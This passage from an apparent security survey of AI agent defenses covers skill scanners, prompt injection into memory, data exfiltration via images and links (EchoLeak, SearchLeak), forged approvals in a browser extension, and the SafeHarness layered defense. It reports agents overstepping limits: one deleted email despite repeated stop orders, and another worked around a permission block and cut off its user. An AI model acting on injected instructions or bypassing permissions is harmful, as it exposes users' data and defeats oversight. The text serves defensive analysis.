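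A vulnerable skill can contribute to a cross-stage failure even if its author is honest. In a sample of 1,218 skills examined more closely, the most common problem, found in 156, was a dependency not pinned to a specific version. Such a skill can be harmless when a scanner examines it and become dangerous later if someone compromises the dependency.

### How far scanners agree

Skill scanners rarely flag the same skills. Holzbauer and colleagues compared five scanners on 27,111 skills from skills.sh. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of them. Of those, 6,032 were flagged by only one scanner and 33 by all five.

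Much of this disagreement seems to come from false alarms. Holzbauer and colleagues took 2,887 cases that two scanners both flagged and compared each skill with the rest of its GitHub project. Only 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious. In a separate check, two reviewers judged all 18 of the repositories they could examine to be benign. Comparing skills with their projects may clear too many of them, since an attacker can build a convincing project around a malicious skill.

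In *ClawHub Security Signals*, Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in 67,453 ClawHub skills. They compared VirusTotal, SkillSpector (NVIDIA's scanner for risky instructions and permissions) and a set of fixed rules for detecting dangerous code. Of the flagged skills, 81.9% were flagged by only one scanner. Koc and colleagues, who work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, conclude that the scanners look for different risks and that a marketplace needs several.

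That conclusion is reasonable, but low agreement doesn't show that the scanners are independent, because rare flags seldom coincide even when they are related. If the scanners were independent, all three would flag the same skill in about 167 cases by chance. They did so in 468 cases, nearly three times as many.

What matters for a stack of defenses is how often the scanners miss the same harmful skills. ClawHub's automated review judged 206 skills malicious. VirusTotal failed to flag 56 of them, the fixed rules 180 and SkillSpector 192. If these misses were independent, the number that all three missed would be

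206 × (56/206) × (180/206) × (192/206) ≈ 46.

The actual number was 50, which looks close to independence. However, the review relies on a language model that takes the scanners' results into account, so a malicious skill with no flags would often receive a clean verdict and never enter the group of 206. The real joint miss rate could therefore be much higher, but we can't estimate how much higher from these data.

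*MMSkillRisk* (2026) provides better evidence that scanners share a weakness. It put malicious instructions into the images that accompany some skills, then ran five public scanners with default settings on 36 altered packages. No scanner flagged more than 11.1% of the packages, and two flagged fewer than 6%. At least 20 of the 36 therefore passed all five scanners, even if no two scanners flagged the same package. Most of the alerts concerned content that was already in the clean versions. The scanners mainly examine text and code, so running several of them adds little protection against instructions in an image. The scanners in AIR's experiment also shared a weakness, because they all examined only the package.

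### What signatures and repeated checks can add

A digital signature combines a fingerprint of a file with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can verify that the secret key's holder signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. The signature doesn't show that the file was safe when it was signed, because a criminal can sign malware and a marketplace can sign a skill that its scanners wrongly cleared. Koc and colleagues describe signing on ClawHub as proposed but not yet implemented, and PolicyLayer cites a similar proposal for MCP tool definitions.

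The table applies this to the cases above.

| Case | What changed after approval | Would a signature have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| MCP tool description | The description on the server | Yes, if it covered the description and the agent's software checked it before each use |
| Cursor configuration | The command under an approved name | Yes, though comparing the old and new text is enough |
| Financial-advice skill | The product list on the publisher's website | No, because the skill stayed the same |
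| AIR's design skill | The page behind a link | No, because the skill stayed the same |
| Paperclip skills | A later version added malware | Only for users who kept the clean version, because the publisher could sign the new one |
| Abandoned repositories | Potentially, the owner of the repository | Yes, because a new owner wouldn't have the old key |

Checking a fingerprint before every use takes almost no computing time. It is more work for someone to review the new version when the check finds a change, and people tend to review less carefully as prompts pile up. Keeping an old version avoids the prompts but also delays security fixes.

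Repeating a full analysis costs more, though a marketplace may still be able to afford it. Holzbauer and colleagues spent $0.0021 to $0.0097 per skill to have a language model compare the skill with its repository. At those prices, a daily check of a marketplace with 67,453 skills, the number in Koc and colleagues' data, would cost roughly $140 to $650 a day. That covers only reading the files, not running the skills or following their links.

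Running a skill can reveal behavior that someone reading it would miss. Zenity (2026) offers a service in which a live agent uses a skill inside a sandbox containing fake passwords and files. The service records which websites the agent contacts, what it installs and which files it touches. Zenity says its research uncovered dozens of malicious skills, including one that had gone undetected for months and been installed more than 250,000 times. However, Zenity was promoting its own product and does not report what share of malicious skills the service misses. Koc and colleagues, who sell no such service, also expect sandbox testing to give the most accurate signal, but they consider it expensive and hard to do for a whole marketplace.

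Even a sandbox test covers only what happens during the test. If someone had tested AIR's skill before the page changed, the agent would have followed genuine documentation and installed a genuine tool. Catching the later change requires a check on the user's own machine when the agent fetches the page or runs what it has downloaded. Unit 42 recommends monitoring outgoing connections and comparing them with the skill's documentation. That would help against a skill that contacts an undisclosed server, but AIR's skill disclosed its link. A stricter rule could require approval for any software that an agent downloads from a new source. This would have interrupted AIR's attack, but it would also interrupt many legitimate installations.

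## Incidents in which planted or lost memory changed later actions

An agent can read a web page, save a note about it, and act on the note three weeks later in a conversation about something else. The input filter checks the page weeks before the action happens, and a judge that checks the action may have access to the note but usually not to the page. A marketplace can ban the publisher of a skill, but an agent writes most of its memory itself.

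### False memories in ChatGPT and Gemini

In May 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger told OpenAI that a web page could make ChatGPT save false memories about its user. OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue, not a security concern. A month later he sent a more damaging demonstration. *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, describes it. When a user asks ChatGPT's Mac app to read a web page, hidden instructions on the page make ChatGPT save a memory. In every later conversation, that memory makes ChatGPT send the user's messages to an outside server by putting them in the address of an image.

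OpenAI had been checking image addresses only in the web version of ChatGPT. In September 2024 it fixed the Mac app too, which closed the route by which the data left. According to Rehberger, a web page could still write anything into memory.

The security firm Radware later used that opening in an attack described in its *ZombieAgent*. A file that the user shares plants a memory that makes ChatGPT carry out the attacker's task before it answers any question. By then, ChatGPT would open web addresses only exactly as it had received them, which should have kept it from adding private data to them, but Radware got data out using unmodified addresses. BeyondMachines' *ZombieAgent attack techniques exploit ChatGPT Connectors to steal data* dates the report to September 2025 and OpenAI's fix to December 16. Blocking the ways data can leave is worthwhile, but it doesn't stop a false memory from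 changing the advice a user gets.

Google had put a defense closer to the memory itself by generally keeping Gemini from calling sensitive tools, including the one that saves memories, while it processed untrusted content. *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* (Embrace The Red, February 2025) describes how Rehberger got around this by delaying the save. His document left an instruction in the conversation to save the memory when the user next typed an ordinary word such as "yes". Gemini was then answering its user, so the restriction no longer applied. Each turn looked acceptable on its own, because Gemini saved nothing while reading the document and the later save followed a real message from the user.

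Google rated both the likelihood and the impact as low. Gemini displays a notice when it saves a memory, so an attentive user could catch the false entry. Google had known of the delayed technique for over a year. Techzine reports that it had responded to earlier attacks by limiting the links Gemini could display, without addressing the underlying problem, which is much the same choice OpenAI made.

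### Planted memories outside research

In February 2026 Microsoft reported that ordinary companies were already trying what Rehberger and Radware had demonstrated. Over 60 days, its researchers examined links in email traffic and found 50 examples, from 31 companies, of attempts to plant a recommendation in an assistant's memory. Typically, a "Summarize with AI" button on a website opens the visitor's assistant with a prefilled request that asks for a summary and tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source.

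Microsoft doesn't say how many of these attempts worked. It reports that success varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce previously reported behavior. Still, defenses at the input stage have trouble catching this method because the text arrives as the user's own message. A filter on outside content wouldn't normally check it, and it looks like an explicit request from the user to store a memory.

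Researchers at Cisco planted memories in Claude Code without having to get the model to write anything. When a user asked Claude Code to set up a project and approved the installation of the packages it needed, one package ran a script that overwrote the agent's memory files for every project on the machine. The version Cisco tested loaded the first 200 lines of a memory file into the system prompt, the instructions that shape how the model responds, so the planted text had unusual authority. The agent then advised storing a secret key directly in a project's shared source code.

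The script also changed the configuration of Claude Code's hooks. The attacker could write to the file that defines the hooks, so they could not be trusted.

Anthropic removed memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50. It also told Cisco that it fully trusts the user's account on the machine, including scripts that run under it, and that users are responsible for vetting the packages they install. This position is defensible, because a malicious script with the user's permissions can steal files without using the agent. But protection then depends on the approval at installation, when the user has little reason to think about the agent's memory.

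### What the experiments grant the attacker

Success rates for memory attacks are hard to compare because the experiments assume different levels of access. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) divides the earlier work into two groups. In one, which includes the 2025 attack MINJA, the attacker is a legitimate user who talks to the agent directly. In the other, which includes MemoryGraft, the attacker can modify the stored memories. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) raises a similar objection to the Zombie Agents attack, which needs the agent to store the same text hundreds of times and would therefore fail against a memory system that deletes duplicates.

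Newer attacks have fewer requirements. *Trojan Hippo* (Das, Piet and colleagues, 2026) describes one that needs only a single untrusted tool result, such as an email, to plant a memory that stays dormant until the user discusses a sensitive subject.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also use one email, and their attacker gets no feedback from the agent. They trained a language model to write the emails by practicing on a simulated agent, then tested it on 56 new cases. An attack counted as successful only if the agent saved the false memory, gave the user no sign of it, and acted on it in a later session. When the agent was checking mail in the background, 87.5% of attacks succeeded on OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, and 71.4% on an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code toolkit and Sonnet 4.6. When the user had asked for the mail check and was reading the reply, the rates fell to 75.0% and 48.2%.

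In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) report that their early attempts to make Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, write hostile text into memory mostly failed. This is compatible with the success Zhang, Zhao and colleagues had with a trained attacker. The handwritten emails they tried for comparison never planted a false memory in GPT-5.4 or Sonnet 4.6. An agent's resistance to crude attempts is therefore little evidence of how well it would resist an adaptive attacker.

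The trained attacker also got past defenses at several stages. A filter on incoming email missed 91.6% of the attacks. An auditor that reviewed the agent's full record of actions missed 93.5% on OpenClaw, though only 40.4% on the Claude Code agent. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues report these rates separately, but if the filter and the OpenClaw auditor faced the same attacks, simple arithmetic limits how much the pair could catch. The joint miss rate must lie between

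91.6% + 93.5% − 100% ≈ 85% and 91.6%.

Even if no two checks had caught the same attack, about 85 in 100 attacks would therefore still have gotten through. With miss rates this high, whether the layers are independent makes little difference.

A much simpler measure was better at preventing fully hidden success. When the user's request also asked the agent to report what it had checked and done, the rate of fully hidden success on OpenClaw fell from 75.0% to 1.8%. But the agent still saved the false memory in 67.9% of cases, and the memory affected later behavior in 48.2%. The report protects users only if they use it to delete the false entry.

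### How long a planted memory lasts

The effect of planted text also depends on what the memory already contains. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues started each run from a clean workspace, which probably favors the attacker. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tested five memory systems with GPT-5.6-Luna by planting one hostile passage in a tool result and then giving the agent a series of ordinary tasks. When the memory already held about 50 harmless conversations, the planted text affected no more than 5.3% of later tasks on any system. It affected none on Letta, which had been among the most vulnerable systems with an empty memory. On Memora, however, 45% of runs still included at least one later task in which the agent did what the attacker wanted, which is enough for an attacker who needs to succeed only once.

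In the same experiments, when runs started with empty memory and used passages tuned to each memory system, the agent carried out the attacker's aim in the first session in 4–26% of runs and in at least one later session in 30–71%. The two ranges aren't directly comparable, because the later sessions offer more opportunities, but in many runs the first session evidently ended with nothing harmful for an execution check to block.

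Storing a memory doesn't guarantee that the agent will use it. Graphiti, a memory system that organizes facts as a network, stored the hostile passage in nearly every run but retrieved it in only about a third of later tasks. In one run that Yang and colleagues examined, Graphiti had kept the passage word for word in its record of the session, but the search returned only extracted facts, which didn't include the passage. A memory system's design can thus act as an unintended defense.

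Gadgil and colleagues began their tests with hostile text already in the agent's files and did not examine how it gets there. Claude Opus 4.7 never followed a planted rule to expose a private key, but in repeated sessions it left the rule in place every time. The weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the same rule in 8 of 10 single-session trials. A user who switches to a cheaper model could therefore be harmed by a rule that Opus had recognized and refused. Each result is based on ten trials, so a count of zero is still compatible with a true rate as high as perhaps one in four.

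An agent that complies with a rule in one session can also become less resistant to it in the next. Haiku's compliance rate rose from 60% to 100% when it met the same rule again, apparently because the project already contained code that followed the rule. GPT-5.2 moved a planted instruction to install a vulnerable package from a minor notes file to the main instruction file, which loads automatically. It never ran the installation itself, so this would look like a good result in a count of successful attacks.

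In *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, Santos de Moura and Güler (2026) gave coding agents, including Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5, project memory files that discouraged safety checks in code. Some agents flagged the file as an attack but still wrote vulnerable code in the same session. Claude Code named the file in about two thirds of its final messages. The other agent, OpenCode, mentioned it almost only in its reasoning, where a developer is unlikely to look.

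Evidence on warnings is mixed. Anthropic and the Swiss university EPFL studied hostile instructions that spread from agent to agent through persistent files. A one-paragraph warning cut the spread to near zero, according to The Hacker News' *AI "Mind Viruses" Can Spread Between Agents Through Persistent Prompt Files* (2026). *Hidden in Memory* (2026), which planted false memories in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, found that defenses of this kind worked inconsistently across models and against adaptive attacks. A warning takes almost no effort to add, so it makes sense to include one, but not to rely on it.

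### An instruction lost in compression

In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent deleted email belonging to Summer Yue, who works on safety and alignment at Meta. No attacker was involved. Yue had asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete from her inbox, and to do nothing until she approved. According to Fortune (2026), the same routine had worked for weeks on a test inbox.

Yue, quoted in Willison (2026), explains that the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which replaces the older part of a long conversation with a shorter version so that the conversation fits in the context window. The shorter version left out her instruction to wait, and the agent deleted messages. Yue ordered it three times from her phone to stop, but it continued, so she ran to the computer to stop it there.

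Yue herself attributed the deletion to compaction. That fits the sequence of events, but it explains only why the deletion began. Compaction shouldn't have removed her orders to stop, because they were new messages, so something else must have kept the agent from acting on them.

A filter for malicious text would have found nothing, because the emails were ordinary and every sentence in the compacted conversation could have been true and harmless. The danger came from a missing sentence. To detect that, a check would have to compare the compacted conversation with the original and look for conditions that had disappeared. Detecting the loss of the words "this week" from the office assistant's note about the side door would require the same kind of comparison.

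The later layers also depended on Yue's lost instruction to wait. She had given the agent access to her mail, and deleting messages was part of the job she had described. An LLM judge reading the compacted conversation would have found only a request to tidy an inbox and an agent doing so. It could have found the instruction if it had a separate, complete log of Yue's messages.

OpenClaw's agent can save important context to its memory files before compaction starts, according to codepointer, in *[OpenClaw] 8 Ways to Stop Agents from Losing Context*. This might help, but the model still chooses what to save and may not follow an instruction it has saved. A permission rule requiring approval for every deletion would have been much more reliable, because it sits outside the conversation, where compaction can't remove it. But it would have produced a great many prompts for an inbox of that size,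 unless Yue could approve deletions in batches.

### Checks at writing, checks at reading, labels and rollback

Four kinds of control apply to memory: checks when the agent saves a note, checks when it loads one for a new task, labels showing where a note came from, and rollback to an earlier state. The table gives estimates of what each control would have done in the cases above, based on how each failure worked, because none of the cases included a test of all four.

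| Case | Check at writing | Check at reading | Origin label | Rollback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2024 | Good chance: the note told ChatGPT to send data out | Good chance, for the same reason | Yes, if the note kept the web page's label | Stops further leaks; can't recover data already sent |
| Gemini, 2025 | Poor, because the note looked like facts about the user; asking the user could work | Poor, for the same reason | Only if the label outlasted the user's reply | Yes, once the user notices |
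| "Summarize with AI" links | Uncertain: the note resembles a real preference | Possible, if advice on a purchase relies on the note | No, unless the system marks text that a link filled in | Yes, once the user notices |
| Claude Code memory files | No, if it covers only the agent's own writes | Yes, if it compares the file with the last approved version | Only if the system distrusts text without a label | Yes, if it also restores the changed settings |
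| Single false email | Uncertain, because the note looks like ordinary information | Uncertain, unless the system verifies the fact elsewhere | Yes, if the note kept the email's label | Yes, if it also removes later copies |
| Yue's inbox | Only by comparing the new text with the old | No, because the instruction is absent | Possibly, if compaction must keep the user's own words | Restores the instruction, not necessarily the emails |

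The main limitation of checks at writing, the only kind in AgentWard's prototype, is that a note can be harmless when the agent saves it. *MemPoison* (2026) found that these checks become sharply less effective when an attack does more than put openly false or hostile text into memory. Some attacks spread their content over several notes that do harm only in combination, and others wait for a trigger. A check at reading can take into account the current task and which notes the agent has loaded together. But it has to run in every session, and it can't recognize a plausible false fact without another source to compare it with.

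Origin labels seem to be the best defense against planted memories, because they don't require anyone to judge whether the text is hostile. But they work only if the label stays with the information through every summary and rewrite. In Rehberger's attack on Gemini, the document's influence passed through Gemini's summary and then the user's "yes", and either step could easily have erased the label. Strict labeling can also exclude useful information. OpenClaw's bar on promoting untrusted material could well keep a useful email about a side door out of long-term memory. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) describes this as an inherent tension, because saving and recalling information freely helps an agent with long tasks but also gives attackers more openings.

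Rollback can help with any kind of bad memory, but only after someone has noticed the problem and worked out when it started. By then the agent may have copied the bad entry elsewhere. In the MemoryDojo runs with tuned passages, 37% to 63% of the later sessions that retrieved hostile text retrieved at least one copy made after the original. Deleting the original entry would have left those copies in place, while restoring the whole memory to an earlier date would also discard every useful note saved since.

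## Incidents in which permitted actions or trusted channels did the harm

An AI office assistant has to read email, search company files, and show links and images in its answers, so a permission system normally allows all of these actions. In the incidents below, the agent or the software around it had permission for almost every step, and the harm came from the combination of steps.

### EchoLeak

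Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant built into Microsoft's office programs. When an employee asks it a question, it searches the email and files that the employee can open and adds what it finds to the model's context window. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that a single email from an outsider could make Copilot leak confidential data. The public catalog of software vulnerabilities lists this flaw, known as EchoLeak, as CVE-2025-32711.

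*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack on Copilot from public reports. The attacker only had to send an email containing instructions for Copilot. When an employee later asked about something confidential, Copilot's search could retrieve the email along with internal files. The instructions then made Copilot put confidential details into the address of an image in its answer, and the employee's software sent those details out when it automatically fetched the image. The employee didn't have to click on anything, and the answer gave no sign that an outside email had influenced it.

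Copilot had three controls that could have stopped this. The table shows the assumption behind each one and the fix that Reddy and Gujral report.

| Control | Stage | Assumption that failed | Reported fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier for injected instructions | Input | Hostile text looks different from ordinary business email | No specific change |
| Filter that removes outside links from answers | Output | Links come in a format that the filter recognizes | Copilot strips the format that got through, and embedded images, from incoming outside content |
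| Content security policy, which limits the sites that a page can load images from | Output | A request to an approved Microsoft address stays with Microsoft | No specific change |

The last assumption failed because the approved list included a Microsoft Teams service that fetched content from other sites. The employee's browser contacted only Microsoft, whose service passed the data on.

Each control stopped a cruder version of the attack. According to Reddy and Gujral, the classifier would have flagged an undisguised instruction to Copilot, the filter would have removed an ordinary link, and the content policy blocked images from the attacker's own site. If the researchers had bypassed only the classifier and the link filter, the employee would still have had to click a link. The layers therefore made the attack harder to build, but the researchers could work on one control at a time until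 they had a way past all three.

None of these controls stopped Copilot from putting a stranger's email and the company's internal files into the same context window, where the email could affect what Copilot did with the files. Reddy and Gujral argue that the attack would have been impossible if Copilot had never used email from unknown outside senders to answer questions about internal projects. Microsoft's patches reportedly added options to restrict its use of outside messages in some situations, though these restrictions also make Copilot ignore some mail that employees need.

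Microsoft began fixing the vulnerability in spring 2025, deployed a fix on its own servers in May and published the vulnerability on June 11. It told customers that they didn't need to do anything and that it had no evidence of real attacks. Microsoft's vulnerability record, which Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces, describes the flaw in one sentence and doesn't explain which controls changed. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft's score accounts for harm spreading beyond the vulnerable component, which may explain part of the difference.

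Reddy and Gujral also rate eight possible defenses against the steps of the attack. The ratings are informed guesses. Reddy and Gujral ran no experiments, although one passage of their paper refers to "our tests". They mark a default of using only internal sources as failing to prevent the leak, which conflicts with their earlier argument that keeping outside email away from internal questions would have prevented it.

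### Allowed destinations as a way out for data

Copilot had leaked data through its answers before. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw from February 2024 in which a phishing email made Copilot search the user's inbox and hide what it found in a link. The data leaked only if the user clicked the link, and Microsoft fixed the flaw that July. Amazon dealt with a similar weakness in Amazon Q, its business assistant, by not displaying links.

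In June 2026 Microsoft published another Copilot vulnerability, which the security company Varonis calls SearchLeak. The victim clicked a link to Microsoft's own site, and Copilot treated text in the link as the user's request. Companies exploited the same weakness with "Summarize with AI" buttons. Copilot searched the victim's mailbox and put what it found into the address of an image. The content policy allowed the browser to load the image because the address belonged to Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Bing then contacted the attacker's server.

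The Next Web points out that a filter that checks domain reputation would also have let the original link through, because it led to microsoft.com. The attack therefore entered and left through addresses that a company would have good reason to trust.

Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) rates SearchLeak as critical but gives it a severity score of only 6.5, partly because the victim has to click. Microsoft had fully mitigated the flaw by the time it published the advisory, and it knew of no attacks.

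SearchLeak appeared about a year after the fix for EchoLeak, and Copilot's content policy still allowed requests to a service that could pass data to an outsider. A list of approved domains limits where the browser sends a request, but not where the receiving service sends the next one. Removing one such service from the list doesn't solve the problem if others remain. One defense Reddy and Gujral propose is an image service that fetches only addresses carrying a valid digital signature. This should work better, because an attacker couldn't sign a made-up address.

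SearchLeak also depended on timing. Copilot had a filter to clean its answers, but the browser requested the image before the filter ran. A test of what the filter removed from finished answers could have produced excellent results without revealing this problem.

A company that monitors its own network can also miss leaks that never cross it. In ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, a crafted email made the agent search the user's Gmail and send data to an outside address. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* explains that the request carrying the data came from the research agent's servers, so the user's browser and the company's monitoring tools might have no record of it. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and a fix followed in early August.

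Input filters can have a similar gap between what they check and what happens later. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) describes an August report of a data leak from the chatbot Grok, in which the filters read the text in one form and the model acted on it in another.

### Approval when the click may not be the user's

Reddy and Gujral rate human approval as effective against more steps of EchoLeak than any other defense. But approval protects users only if the software can tell their actions from those other programs take in their name. In July 2026, Manifold Security reported that Anthropic's browser extension, Claude for Chrome, didn't always make that distinction.

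Claude for Chrome can read web pages and act on sites where the user is logged in. According to The Hacker News (2026), a click on Anthropic's site, claude.ai, could start any of nine built-in tasks, including three that read the user's Gmail, latest Google document and calendar. The extension didn't check whether a person or a script had clicked, so any other extension that could run scripts on claude.ai could start them.

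By default, the user still had to approve the task before Claude read anything. If the user had chosen "Act without asking", the task ran without approval. Manifold scored the flaw's severity at 7.7 out of 10 in the default mode and 9.6 in "Act without asking" mode. The demonstration that The Hacker News describes shows that the check failed, because a forged click started a task, but it doesn't show an attacker receiving the user's mail.

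The limit of nine tasks was a response to an earlier flaw, known as ClaudeBleed. In late April the security company LayerX had found that another extension could give Claude arbitrary instructions. LayerX told CyberScoop that the fix Anthropic issued on May 6 was only partial. Limiting the tasks was an improvement because an attacker could no longer choose the words that Claude received. But as Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) explains, it did not restrict which extensions could request those tasks.

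When approval is on, the user should be able to compare the proposed action with what they wanted. The user never requested a forged task, so an attentive person might be surprised when Claude asks to read their mail. However, someone who has been approving Claude's steps all afternoon could easily mistake the request for part of the current job. Zenity Labs, quoted in ThaiCERT's *Chrome Extension “Claude” Poses Security Risks as Hackers Could Abuse AI*, warned that users may get used to granting permission without reading the details, which fits the decline that Anthropic measured among its paid testers. As with approval given at installation, users can approve more than they intended.

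Approval offers even less protection if a script can answer the approval prompt. The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026) reports that a feature for sending tasks to Claude's desktop app showed its approval prompts in a web page that another browser extension could control. It also reports that Anthropic told the researchers it would retire the feature.

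Manifold reported the forged click to Anthropic on May 21. Anthropic acknowledged the report the next day, then closed it because the earlier ClaudeBleed report already covered the underlying problem and "remains open pending a complete fix". Anthropic marked the internal report meant to cover that fix as resolved before June 9, but The Hacker News found the same flaw in version 1.0.80, dated July 7. As of July 14, Anthropic had not released a patch or responded publicly to Manifold's findings.

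Manifold had also found that the extension could open its side panel with all permission checks turned off, and that the warning appeared only after the session had started. Anthropic replied that only the extension itself could do this, and only for tasks that the user had already told it to run unattended. That answer is fair as long as no flaw elsewhere in the extension gives an outsider the same ability, so the approval layer depends on the rest of the extension.

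In August 2026 Anthropic made the extension generally available under the name Claude in Chrome and changed how it approves actions. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* says that a classifier now compares each action with the user's original request and blocks actions that don't match. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* says this automatic mode is the default in the version of the side panel that runs as a session of Cowork, the company's agent for office work. Users can choose to approve every action themselves, and some high-risk actions, such as downloading a file, still require confirmation.

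The new classifier addresses user fatigue, but it may not help against forged tasks. If a script could still start a task in the user's name, the classifier would compare Claude's actions with the forged request, and they would match. Anthropic reports that, with its safeguards on, no more than 0.3% of test attacks succeeded against any of four recent models. Those tests covered malicious instructions hidden in web content, so they didn't measure how the system would handle a false request that appears to come from the user.

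### An outage without an attacker

In the incidents above, someone misused a permitted action, but Deng and colleagues describe an OpenClaw agent that did harm while trying to carry out its user's request.

The user reported a suspicious web crawler and asked the agent to eliminate the security risk as soon as possible without asking for confirmation. The agent first listed network connections and flagged two addresses. It also found that OpenClaw's gateway, the process that connects the user to the agent, didn't require a login and was exposed to the network.

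It then tried to fix these problems:

- It tried to block the two addresses, but the firewall tool wasn't installed.
- It tried to make the gateway's settings safer, but a permission rule blocked the edit because the file was outside the agent's workspace.
- It tried to restart the gateway in the usual way, but the system couldn't find the service.
- It stopped the running gateway process and tried to start it again by hand.

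The gateway didn't recover. The user lost access to the web interface before the agent had finished its reply.

Deng and colleagues call this intent drift, in which an agent gradually moves from the goal the user authorized to a broader one. They describe a basic diagnostic request that escalated into unauthorized firewall changes. But by their own account, the firewall changes failed, and the user had asked the agent to eliminate the risk, not just diagnose it. How far the agent exceeded its authority is therefore debatable, though the user surely didn't want an outage. Deng and colleagues describe only one run, so we don't know how often an agent would make the same mistake.

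A check that considered each action separately would have had little basis for blocking any of them. Blocking a suspicious address and requiring a login are standard security advice, and administrators routinely restart services. An input filter would have found no hostile text, and the user had told the agent not to ask for approval. The permission rule did stop one action, but the agent treated the block as an obstacle to work around and moved on to the restart.

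The warning signs were in the sequence of the agent's actions. It went from inspecting the system to changing it, and when its changes kept failing, it tried more drastic ones. By the end, the restart seems to have no longer had a purpose, because it might have been needed to apply new settings, but the agent hadn't managed to change any.

To recognize this pattern, a check would need a record of what the user had authorized, fixed at the start so that it couldn't expand with the agent's plan. It would also need the results of earlier actions, including failures and refusals. Anthropic's judge for Claude Code doesn't receive tool results, so in a case like this it would have the attempted commands but might have no evidence that they had failed. The check would also need information about what each action could affect, in this case that stopping the gateway would cut off the user. Finally,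 it would need the authority to pause the agent even though the user had waived confirmation.

Deng and colleagues propose a verifier model that compares the plan with the user's intent, and a monitor that would analyze the full record of actions instead of each one alone. Where possible, the agent would also make changes in an environment that the system could restore if something went wrong. They don't test whether these controls would have prevented the outage. The monitor could also produce many false alarms, because legitimate repair work often starts with an inspection and includes failed attempts.

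A simpler control might have prevented the outage. Deng and colleagues say the system should have required explicit confirmation for firewall changes and service restarts, and a fixed rule can require that for each action separately. The outage is therefore weaker evidence for sequence checks than another of their demonstrations, in which an attacker had the agent build a harmful script through a series of file edits that each looked harmless, and then asked the agent to run it. To detect the danger, a check on the final command would have to connect that command with the earlier edits.

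### Separate flaws and shared ones

The three controls in EchoLeak failed for separate reasons. A link filter that recognized more formats would have stopped that email, even with the same classifier and content policy. SearchLeak also combined separate flaws: Copilot accepted a link's text as a request, a filter ran too late, and the content policy allowed requests to Bing.

Varied layers of defense miss attacks independently, as their designers hope, only if attacks arrive without regard to each layer's flaws. An attacker who has found a way past each control can combine those methods in one message, and all the controls will miss it. We also can't tell from published incidents how often the same controls worked, since researchers have less reason to write about failed attacks.

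The separate flaws in Copilot all depended on the model handling an outsider's instructions together with the company's private data, and on its ability to then write an address that other software would fetch. Designs that restrict data flow try to remove this combination, so that safety doesn't depend on every filter recognizing the attack.

The main problem in Claude for Chrome was the false assumption that a click on claude.ai came from the user. The approval box didn't depend on that assumption, so it still offered some protection unless the user had turned it off. An automatic judge that accepts the request as genuine would share the flaw, even if it evaluated actions by a different method.

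Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, groups Manifold's finding with three other July attacks and argues that they share an underlying flaw. This is reasonable at a general level, because all four became dangerous once people gave agents access to their accounts and the power to act. But The Hacker News reports that the forged click worked with every Claude model Manifold tried, because the bug was in the extension. Making the model more resistant to prompt injection would not have fixed that bug, for which Manifold proposed a one-line code change.

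The OpenClaw outage comes closest to a case where defenses fail for the same reason. Any check that relied on the user's request would have started from the same broad instruction to eliminate the risk without asking. A second LLM judge might not have helped, because it could have interpreted that instruction as broadly as the agent did. A fixed rule against stopping the agent's own gateway would have worked under any interpretation of the request.

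## An experiment on a complete lifecycle defense

Measuring how often a full set of layers stops an attack takes an experiment in which the same agent faces the same attacks with and without the layers. *SafeHarness*, from April 2026, reports such an experiment on a defense with four layers:

- Inform filters everything that enters the context window, including tool results. It strips hidden characters, looks for known attack phrases, and passes suspicious text to a language model that keeps the facts and removes the instructions.
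- Verify examines each proposed tool call. Fixed rules give the call a risk score from 0 to 1, approve it below 0.3 and block it at 0.7 or above. An LLM judge considers the calls in between. If it is uncertain, a second prompt asks whether the user's request or an injected instruction caused the call.
- Constrain limits which tools the agent may use. Each tool has a risk tier, permissions expire, and a signature reveals whether someone has altered a tool's description since its registration.
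- Correct saves the agent's files and memory every three steps and can restore them.

The layers also affect one another. When Inform flags some text, the next tool call goes to the judge even if the rules would have approved it. When the judge diagnoses an injection, Correct restores the last saved state and Constrain withdraws the most dangerous tools, which return after five safe actions in a row. If more than 30% of the last 20 actions broke a rule, a separate monitor sends every later call to the judge.

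The developers claim that these four layers are necessary and sufficient to cover the agent's lifecycle. They argue that the lifecycle has four phases (input, decision, execution and state update), that each phase has its own layer of defense, and that each layer provides something the others can't.

### The agents, tasks and attacks

The developers used the first 200 tasks of Agent-SafetyBench, a collection of 2,000 tasks designed to get an agent to do something unsafe. The correct response to 63% of the 2,000 is to refuse. The developers ran the model DeepSeek-V3.2 in a chat mode and a reasoning mode, and built three agents around it. The ReAct agent alternates between reasoning and tool use for up to five steps. The multi-agent system adds a critic that reviews each proposed action. The self-evolving agent stores skills in memory and refines them as it works. All the tools were simulated.

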